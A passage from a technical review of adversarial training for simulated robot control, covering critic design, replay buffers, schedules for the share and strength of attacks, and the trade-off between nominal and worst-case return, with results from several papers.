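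A simple fix is to give the critic, but not the policy, a label indicating whether the episode is under attack. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so it doesn't need the label at deployment. Tanabe and colleagues' critic receives the physical parameters on the same principle, but no paper here tests a label for attacked episodes.

The VALT-SAC paper tested a separate worst-case critic by adapting WocaR-RL to SAC. Performance declined sharply on all four robots as the attack grew stronger. The paper suggests that this happened because the agent's own update didn't include an adversary, as in the ant runs that collapsed. The result is therefore a reason to avoid training a pessimistic critic alongside a policy that is never trained under attack, but it isn't evidence against using two critics in general.

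SAC also has a pair of critics for a different purpose. It trains both on the same data and uses the lower estimate, to avoid overestimating values. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* argues that attacks make the two disagree more, which pushes the training targets too low. If the critics predict 500 and 300, the target uses 300, which is 100 below their average. The paper's method, RACER, adds the penalty

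$$\frac{(q_0 - q_1)^2}{4(S + \delta)}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates, $S$ is their average size and $\delta$ is a small constant. The paper calls this approximately independent of the reward scale. In fact, doubling all rewards doubles the penalty but quadruples the critic's squared error, so its relative weight halves and may need retuning.

RACER gives the protagonist and the adversary separate critics and buffers, and makes the adversary back off when the robot is close to falling. On the simulated walker, with five seeds, backing off gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring the risk of a fall, while attacking harder near a fall badly destabilised training. Backing off is therefore a tested way to keep the adversary present during data collection without filling the data with falls.

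### Normalising advantages and rewards

A shared critic also distorts the advantages. If it predicts 750 in the example above, nominal actions look about 150 better than expected and attacked ones 450 worse, whatever the agent does. This difference adds noise to the gradient, and PPO's usual advantage normalization doesn't remove it because the average advantage over the batch is already zero.

Rescaling the two sources separately removes it but changes their relative weights. If the standard deviation of attacked advantages is five times that of nominal ones, dividing each source by its own standard deviation cuts the weight of an attacked step, relative to a nominal one, to a fifth of what it was. In principle, it is better to subtract each source's own mean and divide both by a common standard deviation, which keeps the intended weights. None of these papers tests any of the three options.

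There is a little evidence about rescaling rewards. The VALT-SAC paper reports that rescaling them using running statistics of episode returns, as PPO implementations often do, made learning on the half-cheetah extremely slow, so the method was dropped. The paper attributes the slow learning to the delay in updating the statistics. Switching between environments with very different returns could make that delay more harmful.

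### What a replay buffer does to the share

Older transitions in a replay buffer can change the share of attacked data. Suppose the buffer keeps every transition from a one-million-step run. If the first half of the run is nominal and half the steps in the second half are attacked, only 25% of the buffer is attacked data at the end of training.

Prioritised replay complicates this further by sampling transitions with large prediction errors more often. Attacked transitions are probably harder to predict, so they may make up a larger share of the training samples than of the buffer. The SAC experiments in the VALT-SAC paper all used prioritised replay, so the rates it compares apply to data collection, and the share in training may have differed. Keeping nominal and attacked transitions in separate buffers and drawing a fixed number from each would control the share exactly, but none of these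 papers tests this.

What the buffer should store depends on the attack. For perturbed actions, Tessler and colleagues store the action the robot executed, so old transitions remain correct however the adversary changes. For false observations, storing the true state lets the trainer compute a fresh attack at every update, as VALT-SAC does. For pushes, the outcome depends on the force as well as the action. If the buffer leaves out the force, the critic trains on a mixture of every past adversary's pushes, with no data to distinguish them.

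## Setting the adversarial share over time

The adversarial share can stay constant through training, rise steadily, or depend on how well the agent is doing. Ayabe and colleagues compared all three on the same simulated robots. Their method pretrains an agent on recorded data, then fine-tunes it while applying stored torque errors with probability $q$.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The first stage takes 5 million training steps on recordings of an expert, without running the simulator. It uses TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that penalises the policy for straying from the recorded actions. The penalty keeps the policy away from actions the critic wasn't trained on, but it also discourages the policy from compensating for a weak motor. If a knee delivers only 70% of the intended torque, the policy has to command about 1.43 times as much torque as the expert did. Ayabe and colleagues therefore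 dropped the penalty during fine-tuning. When they kept it in a separate test, the policies adapted more slowly and ended up performing slightly worse.

The torque errors come from differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate error vectors, each with one entry per joint. To make a new candidate, it adds the scaled difference between two members to a third. It then runs the robot with the new errors and keeps them if they lower the return more than the candidate they would replace.

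The paper's text describes $q$ as the probability of a fault in each episode, but the pseudocode applies it at each step, with a single error vector for the whole episode. A fault such as a weak knee therefore switches on and off during training, whereas in the final tests it is always on. With $q = 0.1$, the fixed value for the half-cheetah and the ant, a given run of ten steps has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being faulty throughout. If the algorithm chose once per episode whether to apply the fault, about a tenth of the training episodes would have it on throughout, as in the tests.

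Fine-tuning with a fixed share still worked well. On the scale where an expert scores 100, the pretrained hopper scored 111.1 undisturbed and 13.7 under adversarial errors. After a million steps of fine-tuning with $q = 0.5$, it scored 84.3 undisturbed and 83.5 under adversarial errors. A hopper trained from scratch under attack scored 80.9 and 57.0 in the same two conditions. The ant's adversarial score was −21.0 before fine-tuning and 91.6 after it, compared with 24.0 when training from scratch. These comparisons with training from scratch are uneven because the pretrained robots also had expert data. The adversary explains little of the hopper's 27-point loss in normal conditions, since fine-tuning without errors also lowered that score, to 88.5.

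### Fixed, rising and adaptive shares

The linear schedule raises $q$ by the same amount at each update until it reaches a maximum. The adaptive schedule runs the current policy for several test episodes at regular intervals and averages the scores into $R_n$. It smooths that number and moves $q$ in proportion to the change:

$$\bar R_n = \beta R_n + (1-\beta)\bar R_{n-1}, \qquad q \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(q + \eta\,(\bar R_n - \bar R_{n-1}),\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

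Ayabe and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9, so the newest evaluation makes up 90% of the average, with little smoothing. The step size $\eta$ was 1.0 for the hopper, 0.7 for the half-cheetah and 0.3 for the ant. They chose the linear schedule's maximum so that both schedules applied the errors equally often on average over 3 million steps. The fixed-share runs lasted 1 million steps.

| Robot | Test errors | 1M steps: fixed / linear / adaptive | 2M steps: linear / adaptive | 3M steps: linear / adaptive |
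|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 84.3 / 95.1 / 100.2 | 86.8 / 75.0 | 76.5 / 97.5 |
| Hopper | Random | 89.3 / 71.4 / 92.5 | 76.2 / 74.2 | 85.6 / 93.8 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 83.5 / 30.7 / 87.9 | 85.2 / 88.2 | 79.1 / 81.5 |
| Half-cheetah | None | 89.7 / 91.7 / 89.0 | 91.9 / 93.8 | 88.7 / 93.0 |
| Half-cheetah | Random | 73.8 / 74.8 / 70.9 | 78.0 / 79.0 | 74.0 / 76.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Adversarial | 55.3 / 58.7 / 63.4 | 72.4 / 69.2 | 76.4 / 75.1 |
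| Ant | None | 130.0 / 125.0 / 124.8 | 130.5 / 131.0 | 123.7 / 130.8 |
| Ant | Random | 99.6 / 91.9 / 95.5 | 90.3 / 97.3 | 98.8 / 110.1 |
| Ant | Adversarial | 91.6 / 84.6 / 98.2 | 104.2 / 115.7 | 117.7 / 118.5 |

The most striking difference is in the hopper's adversarial score after a million steps, which was 30.7 with the linear schedule and 83.5 with the fixed share. This is weak evidence about which schedule is better, because the linear run was only a third of the way through. If $q$ started at zero, it averaged at most one sixth over those steps, compared with one half in the fixed run. By 2 million steps, the linear run's score had reached 85.2.

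At 1 million steps, the adaptive schedule beat the fixed share by 4 to 8 points under attack on all three robots. This advantage is suggestive at most, because each setting had only five runs and the fixed runs had standard deviations of 7 to 18 points. The gains were larger at 3 million steps, but there was no fixed-share run of that length for comparison. Some of these gains may come from longer training, and some from $q$ rising closer to the test condition, where the fault is always on.

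The linear and adaptive schedules are easier to compare because they had the same length and average share. At 3 million steps, their adversarial scores were within about 2 points of each other on every robot. The adaptive schedule did better in normal conditions, by 4 points on the half-cheetah, 7 on the ant and 21 on the hopper. But the hopper's normal score under the adaptive schedule had been 75.0 a million steps earlier, so the 21-point advantage depends heavily on when training stopped.

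Ayabe and colleagues also varied the linear schedule's maximum adversarial share from 0.1 to 1.0. On all three robots, a higher maximum raised the adversarial score and lowered the normal one. The final share therefore matters a good deal, whatever the shape of the schedule.

### What the adaptive rule responds to

As long as $q$ stays between 0 and 1, the changes in the adaptive rule add up to

$$q_n = q_0 + \eta\,(\bar R_n - \bar R_0)$$

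The share is thus a linear function of the current smoothed score. When the score levels off, so does $q$, even if the policy could handle a larger share. If the starting average $\bar R_0$ is the score of a pretrained policy already near expert level, $q$ can barely rise.

The test episodes use the current $q$, so raising the share lowers the next score, which pulls the share back down. Suppose a policy scores 1 (expert level) without the fault and loses 0.8 when the fault is always on. Its score at share $q$ is about $1 - 0.8q$. With $\eta = 1$, $q_0 = 0$ and $\bar R_0 = 0.4$, the share settles at about 0.33, the solution of $q = 1 - 0.8q - 0.4$. If the policy learns to lose only 0.2, the share rises to 0.5.

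This feedback prevents runaway difficulty, but it doesn't protect nominal return. If the same policy learned to lose only 0.1 under attack while its nominal score fell to 0.8, the share would still rise from 0.33 to 0.36. Ayabe and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated the adaptive experiment with other algorithms, pretraining with implicit Q-learning and fine-tuning with SAC. Over 3 million steps, the hopper's adversarial score rose from 15.8 to 66.9, while its nominal score fell from 107.6 to 73.6. A designer who wants to preserve nominal return must measure it separately and adjust the schedule accordingly.

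The paper also derives a limit on how fast the share can rise. Let $J(\pi, q)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ at share $q$, and suppose that changing $q$ by some amount never changes the return by more than $L$ times that amount. If training at the current share has just gained $\Delta J$, the expected return after the next increase is no lower than before, provided that

$$|q_{n+1} - q_n| \le \frac{\Delta J}{L}$$

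If switching the fault from always off to always on lowers performance by 80 points, $L$ is at least 80. $q$ can then rise by at most 0.05 after a gain of 4 points. A linear schedule exceeds this limit once learning slows, because its steps stay the same size while $\Delta J$ shrinks.

The limit suggests keeping $\eta$ below $1/L$. Under constant adversarial errors, the pretrained policies lost 0.97, 0.85 and 1.41 of expert performance on the hopper, half-cheetah and ant, so $1/L$ is at most 1.03, 1.18 and 0.71. The step sizes that worked best in the paper's tuning (1.0, 0.7 and 0.3) are all below these bounds, but $L$ could be larger because it has to cover every policy met in training. Ayabe and colleagues use the same argument to explain why linear schedules hurt normal performance, but the inequality only concerns return at the current share, so it doesn't guarantee nominal return.

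### How the replay buffer fills with perturbed data

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the linear schedule's losses in normal conditions to a bias towards heavily perturbed transitions. The replay buffer makes this bias build up gradually. Suppose $q$ rises from 0 to 1 over 3 million steps and the buffer holds the latest million transitions:

| Steps so far | Current $q$ | Perturbed share of the buffer |
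|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 million | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 million | 1.00 | 0.83 |

If $q$ then stayed at 1 for another million steps, no nominal transitions would be left. The policy would keep training on a critic that was no longer being trained on examples of healthy motors.

Ayabe and colleagues' replay buffer makes this worse because it stores the action the policy intended, together with the reward and next state that the perturbed action produced, whereas Tessler and colleagues store the executed action. Ayabe and colleagues' critic therefore learns the average result of an intended action over healthy and faulty motors, weighted by the buffer's current mix. As the perturbed share grows, the critic's estimates shift towards the results for faulty motors, and the policy compensates for faults even when the motors are healthy.

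The buffer also delays the effect of the adaptive schedule. If the rule cuts $q$ from 0.8 to 0.4 when the buffer is 80% perturbed, the next 100,000 steps replace only a tenth of the contents, and the perturbed share falls only to 76%. The policy may keep getting worse in the meantime, causing the rule to cut $q$ further than necessary. This delay could explain the swings in the hopper's normal scores, but no experiment has tested this. Separate buffers for nominal and perturbed transitions would let a change in the share take effect at once.

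Old nominal data can also hinder fine-tuning. Ayabe and colleagues started fine-tuning with different amounts of the expert recordings in the buffer. The half-cheetah and ant learned faster and performed better in the end with some of this data, but adding more than 10% made no difference. The hopper did better with little or none, probably because its movements under attack differ more from the expert's.

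### Changing the strength instead of the frequency

A schedule can also keep the frequency of attacks fixed and make the attacks stronger, most obviously by raising the perturbation limit step by step. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) tried this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* on agents that play Atari games from screen images, with an adversary that alters the pixels, and found that it worked extremely poorly.

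At each level of the rising limit, Wu and Vorobeychik's method repeats adversarial training several times from the best model so far and passes only the best result to the next level. It also tests that model at higher limits and can skip any level the model already withstands. In Pong, the resulting agents played almost flawlessly when the adversary could change each pixel by up to 25 on a scale of 255. The strongest earlier agent of the same type scored −17.7 at a limit of 5, where the worst possible score is −21. Part of the improvement comes from selection, which requires several training runs per level. One version of the method also retrains whenever the nominal reward drops below a threshold, and stops if the reward stays there for several levels in a row. This version therefore checks nominal return directly, which the adaptive rule for $q$ does not do.

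Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, instead control how well the adversary chooses its attacks. In their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), the adversary may push at full force from the start but at first pushes almost at random. Its policy is

$$\nu(b \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-Q(s, b)/\alpha\right)$$

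where $Q(s, b)$ is the protagonist's expected return after push $b$ and $\alpha$ is a temperature. Suppose one push would leave the protagonist with a return of 10 and another with 12. At $\alpha = 10$ the adversary picks the more harmful push 55% of the time, at $\alpha = 1$ it does so 88% of the time, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ practically always. VALT-SAC's annealed attack changes in the same way.

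QARL draws the temperature from a gamma distribution whose mean starts at 0.05 and has a target of 0.001. After each iteration, it moves the distribution as close to the target as two constraints allow. The protagonist's expected return must stay above a threshold $\xi$, and the distribution may change only by a limited amount, measured by the KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). If the return is too low, the temperature stays where it is or goes back up. The return thresholds are low. For the hopper, Reddi and colleagues describe any policy below $\xi$ as catastrophically poor, so the constraint prevents collapse but tolerates a considerable loss of return.

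They tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. The figures below are average changes relative to SAC trained without an adversary. The researchers interpret the first column as nominal performance. The second column is for tests without an adversary in which physical properties such as mass and friction were changed.

| Method | What changes during training | Performance | Robustness |
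|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Nothing | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | Force limit, linearly | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | Force limit, by QARL's rule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Temperature, by QARL's rule | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The force curriculum is the most useful comparison because it shares QARL's update rule and thresholds and differs mainly in what they control. Its poor result shows that adapting to the agent's progress isn't enough by itself. One possible reason for QARL's advantage is that its random, full-force pushes expose the protagonist to large disturbances from the start without targeting its weak points, whereas under a small force limit the protagonist first learns to move in nearly undisturbed conditions and has to adjust later. Reddi and colleagues did not test this explanation. The linear method's adversary also acts through the protagonist's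 own motors, so that method's results can't be attributed to its schedule alone.

The pace still matters in QARL. When Reddi and colleagues allowed only tiny changes in the temperature distribution, the adversary was still partly random at the end of training. When they allowed large ones, the adversary's behaviour changed too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt, so the return dropped and the curriculum stopped advancing.

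### Growing the uncertainty set

In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) schedule the size of the uncertainty set and collect all their data in the nominal environment. The uncertainty set contains every transition kernel whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most $\epsilon$. Training starts with $\epsilon$ near 0, and the target is $\epsilon = 1$.

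Their method, DR-SPCRL, sets the pace by the cost of robustness. Calculating the worst case involves an auxiliary number $\beta$, unrelated to the smoothing factor above, which measures how much value the agent would lose if the set grew slightly. A small network learns to estimate it. After each round of training,

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon - \lambda\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta] + 2\kappa\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{target}})\right)$$

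where $\lambda$ is a step size and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the pull towards the target. The set grows quickly when robustness is cheap and more slowly, or not at all, when it is expensive. It may also stop short of the target. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 100$ and an average $\beta$ of 0.5, the update comes to rest at $\epsilon \approx 0.75$.

Satheesh and colleagues compared this rule with several others on four robots, using PPO, DDPG and SAC with five seeds each. The table gives average returns for PPO when the test multiplies each physical parameter by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

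| How $\epsilon$ changes | Half-cheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 (ordinary PPO) | 856 | 915 | 562 |
| Stays at 1 | 998 | 393 | 394 |
| Rises linearly from 0 to 1 | 617 | 637 | 585 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 1,083 | 503 | 383 |
| Rises when the robust value levels off | 665 | 908 | 566 |
| DR-SPCRL | 1,602 | 1,078 | 654 |

Starting with the full uncertainty set badly hurt performance on the walker and hopper, and the hopper's learning curve under PPO was nearly flat. DR-SPCRL came first or second in 154 of the 180 combinations of algorithm, robot and test, but with DDPG on the hopper, a random $\epsilon$ gave higher returns than DR-SPCRL at every level of changed physics. Training lasted only a million steps, and the half-cheetah's returns under PPO were far below the 4,000 or more that other PPO-based methods reach, so the results partly reflect how quickly agents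 learn under each schedule.

The theory also fits these experiments poorly. The KL divergence is infinite for any kernel that can produce a next state the nominal kernel cannot. MuJoCo's physics are deterministic once the state and action are fixed, so the set contains only the nominal dynamics at every finite $\epsilon$. The exact value of $\beta$ is then zero, and the update would move $\epsilon$ smoothly to its target regardless of what the agent had learned. The measured gains presumably come from how the networks approximate the calculation. They support the algorithm as run but are only weak evidence that the performance lost to robustness is a good signal for pacing.

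### Replaying difficult levels

Prioritised level replay, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, doesn't move along a single scale of difficulty. It treats the environment as a collection of levels, which for a robot could be combinations of mass and friction. At each iteration a weighted coin decides between two options:

1. Draw a new level at random, train on it and record a score for it.
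2. Pick a stored level, favouring high scores and levels whose scores are out of date, then train on it and update its score.

The score estimates how much the agent can still learn from the level. It is often the average size of the critic's errors on that level. A level the agent has mastered gets a low score because its return is predictable, and so does an impossible level once the critic has learned to expect failure. The method therefore tends to concentrate on levels between these extremes, without training an adversary.

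In a later variant, the agent learns only from replayed levels. It still runs through each new level to score it, but discards the experience, so random levels no longer pull the policy towards average conditions. If training reaches equilibrium and the scores measure regret exactly, the policy minimises its largest regret over all levels. The variant needs more simulation time because, when new and replayed levels are equally likely, about half the steps don't update the policy.

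Neither version guarantees that the agent will train in the nominal environment. The standard mass and friction are one level among many, and they drop out of replay once the agent has mastered them. A trainer who needs high nominal return can reserve a fixed part of every batch for the nominal environment and let replay fill the rest. Satheesh and colleagues tested ACCEL, a related method that replays high-scoring levels and makes small edits to them. On the test in the table above, it averaged 904 on the half-cheetah, 653 on the walker and 364 on the hopper, behind DR-SPCRL on all three. However, the levels in their adaptation differed only in the value of $\epsilon$, so replay had little of the variety it is meant to exploit.

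### Choosing a schedule

No study has compared these schedules with a well-tuned fixed share at equal training length, so it makes sense to start with a fixed share and try a schedule only if that fails.

1. Test the starting policy with the attack always off and always on. The difference gives a lower bound on $L$.
2. Train with two or three fixed shares, such as 0.1 and 0.5, for the full budget. Any schedule has to beat these runs at the same number of steps.
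3. If the agent doesn't learn to move at all, pretrain it in the nominal environment or start the share at zero. If it becomes robust but loses too much nominal return, lower the final share before changing the shape of the schedule.
4. If a rising share is still necessary, raise it only after the agent has improved at the current level, by no more than the gain divided by $L$. Pause when nominal return drops below a chosen threshold.
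5. Hold the final share until the replay buffer has turned over completely. Then compare several checkpoints, since the hopper's normal score moved by more than 20 points between them.

The learning curves need to show return with the attack off and with it always on. Return at the current share is misleading on its own, because it drops whenever the share rises, even if the policy hasn't changed. A short dip is normal if return recovers before the next increase. If each dip starts before return has recovered from the last one, the share is rising too fast.

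A fall in both curves at once is a more serious sign. Between 2 and 3 million steps of the linear schedule, the hopper's normal score fell from 86.8 to 76.5 and its adversarial score from 85.2 to 79.1, so the extra perturbed training was no longer improving robustness. If nominal return falls while attacked return stays flat near its starting level, the attack is probably too strong to learn from, and lowering the limit on its strength may help more than lowering the adversarial share. An adaptive schedule that changes the difficulty too quickly can appear to stall, with the difficulty moving up and down around the same value as the return keeps crossing the threshold. Smaller steps should then let the difficulty advance.

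## The cost in normal performance

Training against an adversary often lowers the nominal return (the return without attack). In the VALT-SAC experiments, collecting all data under attack reduced the half-cheetah's nominal return by 44%. The nominal and adversarial environments may conflict, so that no policy is best in both and the designer can only choose how much nominal return to give up. Alternatively, a policy that does well in both may exist but training fails to find it, in which case a better algorithm could recover the loss.

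### Conflict between the environments

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study problems small enough to solve exactly, so a training failure can't be the cause of any loss. They give each policy a nominal return $P(\pi)$ and a worst-case return $R(\pi)$, and maximise

$$\lambda P(\pi) + (1-\lambda) R(\pi), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

With $\lambda = 1-p$, this is the objective when a share $p$ of episodes is attacked. Xu and Mannor call a policy Pareto efficient if no other policy with the same worst-case return has a higher nominal return. Every Pareto-efficient policy maximises the weighted sum for some $\lambda$, so varying $\lambda$ gives the whole trade-off curve.

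The worked example is a machine that wears out in stages. At each stage the operator either replaces it at a known cost or keeps running it at a cost that becomes higher and less certain with wear. The policy that minimizes nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most robust policy raises the nominal cost by 12%, to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%, to 25.68. A cautious operator presumably replaces the machine earlier, which is wasteful if running costs turn out as expected.

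In this example only the costs are uncertain. When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, as with unknown friction, the best compromise may require memory. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, an agent can reach the same state by two paths, one of which is impossible under the nominal dynamics. The safe action gives a reward of 5, and the risky one gives 8 under the nominal dynamics but 4 in the worst case. If nominal and worst-case performance are weighted equally, an agent that arrived by the ordinary path should take the risk, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. If it arrived by the other path, the dynamics can't be nominal, so it should take the safe action. A policy that uses only the current state can't distinguish the two cases, so it gives up more performance than the trade-off requires.

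### Training that misses a good joint policy

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, argue that when the adversary falsifies observations, much of the loss in normal performance comes from training failure. In their model, the adversary may only use false observations that leave the optimal action unchanged. The best ordinary policy therefore acts correctly even when deceived, which makes it the best robust policy too. Any difference in results between ordinary and adversarial training must come from the search for that policy.

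Policy-gradient training increases return in small steps and can stop at a stationary point, where no small change to the policy helps. The strongest adversary creates more of these points because it greatly lowers the return of fragile policies but hardly lowers that of robust ones. If the only gradual route from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, training gets stuck at the poor one.

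Li and colleagues give an example with two states in which the same action is optimal. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the agent takes it in state 1, and $\beta$ the probability that it takes it in state 2. These are the average returns without an adversary:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0,\ \beta = 0$ | −0.65 |
| $\alpha = 0,\ \beta = 1$ | 0.23 |
| $\alpha = 1,\ \beta = 1$ | 1.03 |
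| $\alpha = 1,\ \beta = 0$ | −2.09 |

The action helps in state 1 only if the agent also takes it at least 78% of the time in state 2. Ordinary training starting from $\alpha = \beta = 0$ first raises $\beta$, then $\alpha$, and reaches 1.03.

Suppose an adversary can make each state look like the other. If the agent raises $\beta$ slightly, the adversary swaps the states and the agent takes the action in state 1, where that action does harm. Raising both probabilities together also lowers the return at first. The agent therefore stays at −0.65, although the swap has no effect on the policy worth 1.03. About a third of starting policies end up at this poor stationary point.

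The assumption behind this argument can hold only approximately for real robots, because the best torque changes at least slightly with almost any change in posture. The argument can still be tested, because if training failure causes most of the loss, a different algorithm should be able to improve nominal and worst-case return at the same time.

### BARPO

Li and colleagues' algorithm, bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation (BARPO), gives the adversary a different goal. Instead of the most damaging false observation, the adversary looks for the one that most changes the policy's action probabilities:

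$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\right)$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of observations within the attack limit. A large change in behaviour isn't necessarily harmful, so this adversary is weaker and lowers the return of fragile policies less. In the two-state example it always swaps the states. The agent can learn to act well on swapped observations and so reach the optimum, but on the way it passes through policies that do very badly without an attack.

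In the full method, each gradient step minimises the usual PPO loss on true observations plus $\kappa$ times the loss on false ones. The false observations get half the total weight when $\kappa = 1$, about 23% when $\kappa = 0.3$ and about 9% when $\kappa = 0.1$. The robot collects its data without attacks, so these are shares of the loss weight, not of episodes. The attack limit rises from zero over the first three quarters of training.

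Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and tested the median agent over 50 episodes, without an attack and under six kinds of attack on its observations. The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
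| Strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Strongest adversary and ordinary updates | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,085 | 5,388 / 1,185 |
| BARPO's adversary alone | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| BARPO's adversary and ordinary updates | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On every robot, training against BARPO's adversary alone gave higher nominal and worst-case returns than training against the strongest adversary, though the hopper's worst-case return was only slightly higher. The policies trained against the strongest adversary were therefore not Pareto efficient, and conflict between the normal and adversarial environments can't explain all of their loss in normal performance. The difference was largest on a simulated humanoid with 17 action dimensions, where nominal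 return was 5,227 after ordinary training, 551 after training against the strongest adversary and 6,177 after training against BARPO's adversary alone.

Adding ordinary updates to training against the strongest adversary restored the nominal return almost completely, and on the hopper raised it above its original level. On the half-cheetah and ant, however, the worst-case return stayed about the same or fell. Nominal training can therefore restore the basic skill without making the policy more robust.

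The strongest-adversary baseline may be harsher than the theory requires. In the paper's pseudocode, the adversary picks its false observation after seeing the agent's action. No real attacker has this advantage, though Advis also assumes it. Some of the baseline's losses may therefore come from this extra pessimism rather than from the poor stationary points.

BARPO still leaves some trade-off between nominal and worst-case return, as tests with different values of $\kappa$ show. On the half-cheetah, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the nominal return by 296 points and raised the worst-case return by 2,432. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 lowered the nominal return by another 994 points and raised the worst-case return by only 255. On the ant, going from 0.1 to 1 lowered the nominal return from 5,596 to 5,024 and raised the worst-case return from 439 to 2,825. On the hopper, 0.3 was best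 on both measures. With a good algorithm, then, an agent can gain a fair amount of robustness with little loss of nominal return, but the last gains can require a large loss.

These attacks all alter observations, and as Li and colleagues note, robustness to them doesn't necessarily carry over to changed dynamics. The best gait on ice may differ from the best gait on carpet, so conflict between the normal and adversarial environments is a more likely cause of lost normal performance when friction or mass changes.

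### The break-even share of attacked episodes

Whether a robust policy is worth its nominal cost depends on how often attacks occur in use. On the walker, training against the strongest adversary lowered the nominal return from 4,662 to 2,095 and raised the worst-case return from 336 to 1,270. If a share $p$ of episodes is under attack, the two policies have the same average return when

$$4662(1-p) + 336p = 2095(1-p) + 1270p$$

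which gives $p = 2567/(2567 + 934) \approx 0.73$. The robust policy has the higher average only if more than about 73% of episodes are under attack. In general, the break-even share is the nominal loss divided by the sum of the nominal loss and the gain under attack.

| Robot | Nominal loss | Gain under attack | Break-even share | Break-even share for full BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 980 | 922 | 52% | Better at any share |
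| Walker | 2,567 | 934 | 73% | Better at any share |
| Half-cheetah | 3,636 | 1,292 | 74% | 6% |
| Ant | 3,672 | 4,755 | 44% | 6% |

The ant's break-even share is lower than the walker's because the ordinary ant does so badly under attack. The last column compares full BARPO with ordinary PPO in the same way. BARPO has the higher average on the half-cheetah and ant even when as few as about one episode in 17 is under attack.

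The calculation assumes that every attacked episode contains the most damaging of the six attacks for that policy. Under a milder disturbance, random sensor noise within the same limit, the ordinary walker still scored 4,628 and the robust one 1,815. So if noise is the only disturbance, the ordinary policy is better however often the noise occurs.

Average return also leaves out harm that the reward doesn't measure, such as damage to the robot. If repairs subtract an extra 5,000 points from the ordinary walker's return in each attacked episode and nothing from the robust walker's, the break-even share drops from 73% to 30%. The figures are also uncertain, because each comes from a single median agent. The robust walker's nominal return had a standard deviation of 983 between episodes.

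The 73% figure comes from comparing two trained policies under an assumed rate of attack during deployment, so it is not a recommendation for how much of training should be adversarial. Training with a different adversarial share would have produced different policies, and a third policy may outperform both, as BARPO's does on the walker.

### When nominal return goes up

Some studies find that adversarial training improves the nominal return. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* reports this for two algorithms, OA-PPO and OA-TD3, which train against bounded errors in the agent's actions. Both add a second critic to the ordinary one. The new critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, estimates the return if the worst error occurs at every later step. In OA-TD3, the policy $\mu$ maximises

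$$\omega\,Q(s, \mu(s)) + (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s, \mu(s) + \delta^*)$$

where $\delta^*$ is the worst error for the current action and $\omega$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot collects its data without an adversary, which appears only in the updates.

OA-PPO's nominal return was 6 to 9% higher than PPO's on the ant, walker and hopper. Under the strongest attack, the hopper's return rose from 1,473 to 2,575. The nominal gains are weak evidence, however, since on each robot the difference was smaller than its standard error. Some of OA-TD3's gains were larger:

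| Robot | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | OA-TD3 without gradient projection | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 5,330 | 5,587 | 6,228 |
| Walker | 3,953 | 3,830 | 4,227 | 4,725 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,887 | 3,073 | 3,618 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,745 | 11,167 | 10,458 | 12,088 |

All these returns are without an attack. The half-cheetah's 24% gain is more than three times its standard error and the walker's is about twice its own, but the ant's and hopper's are within the noise or close to it.

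In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while an adversary altered the engine commands at every step. Agents trained with one way of limiting the attack matched the ordinary agent's score of 2.21 without attacks, while those trained with the other scored 1.74. The first group scored even higher, 2.39, under attack. Tan and colleagues suggest that the perturbations led these agents to try trajectories the ordinary agent never explored.

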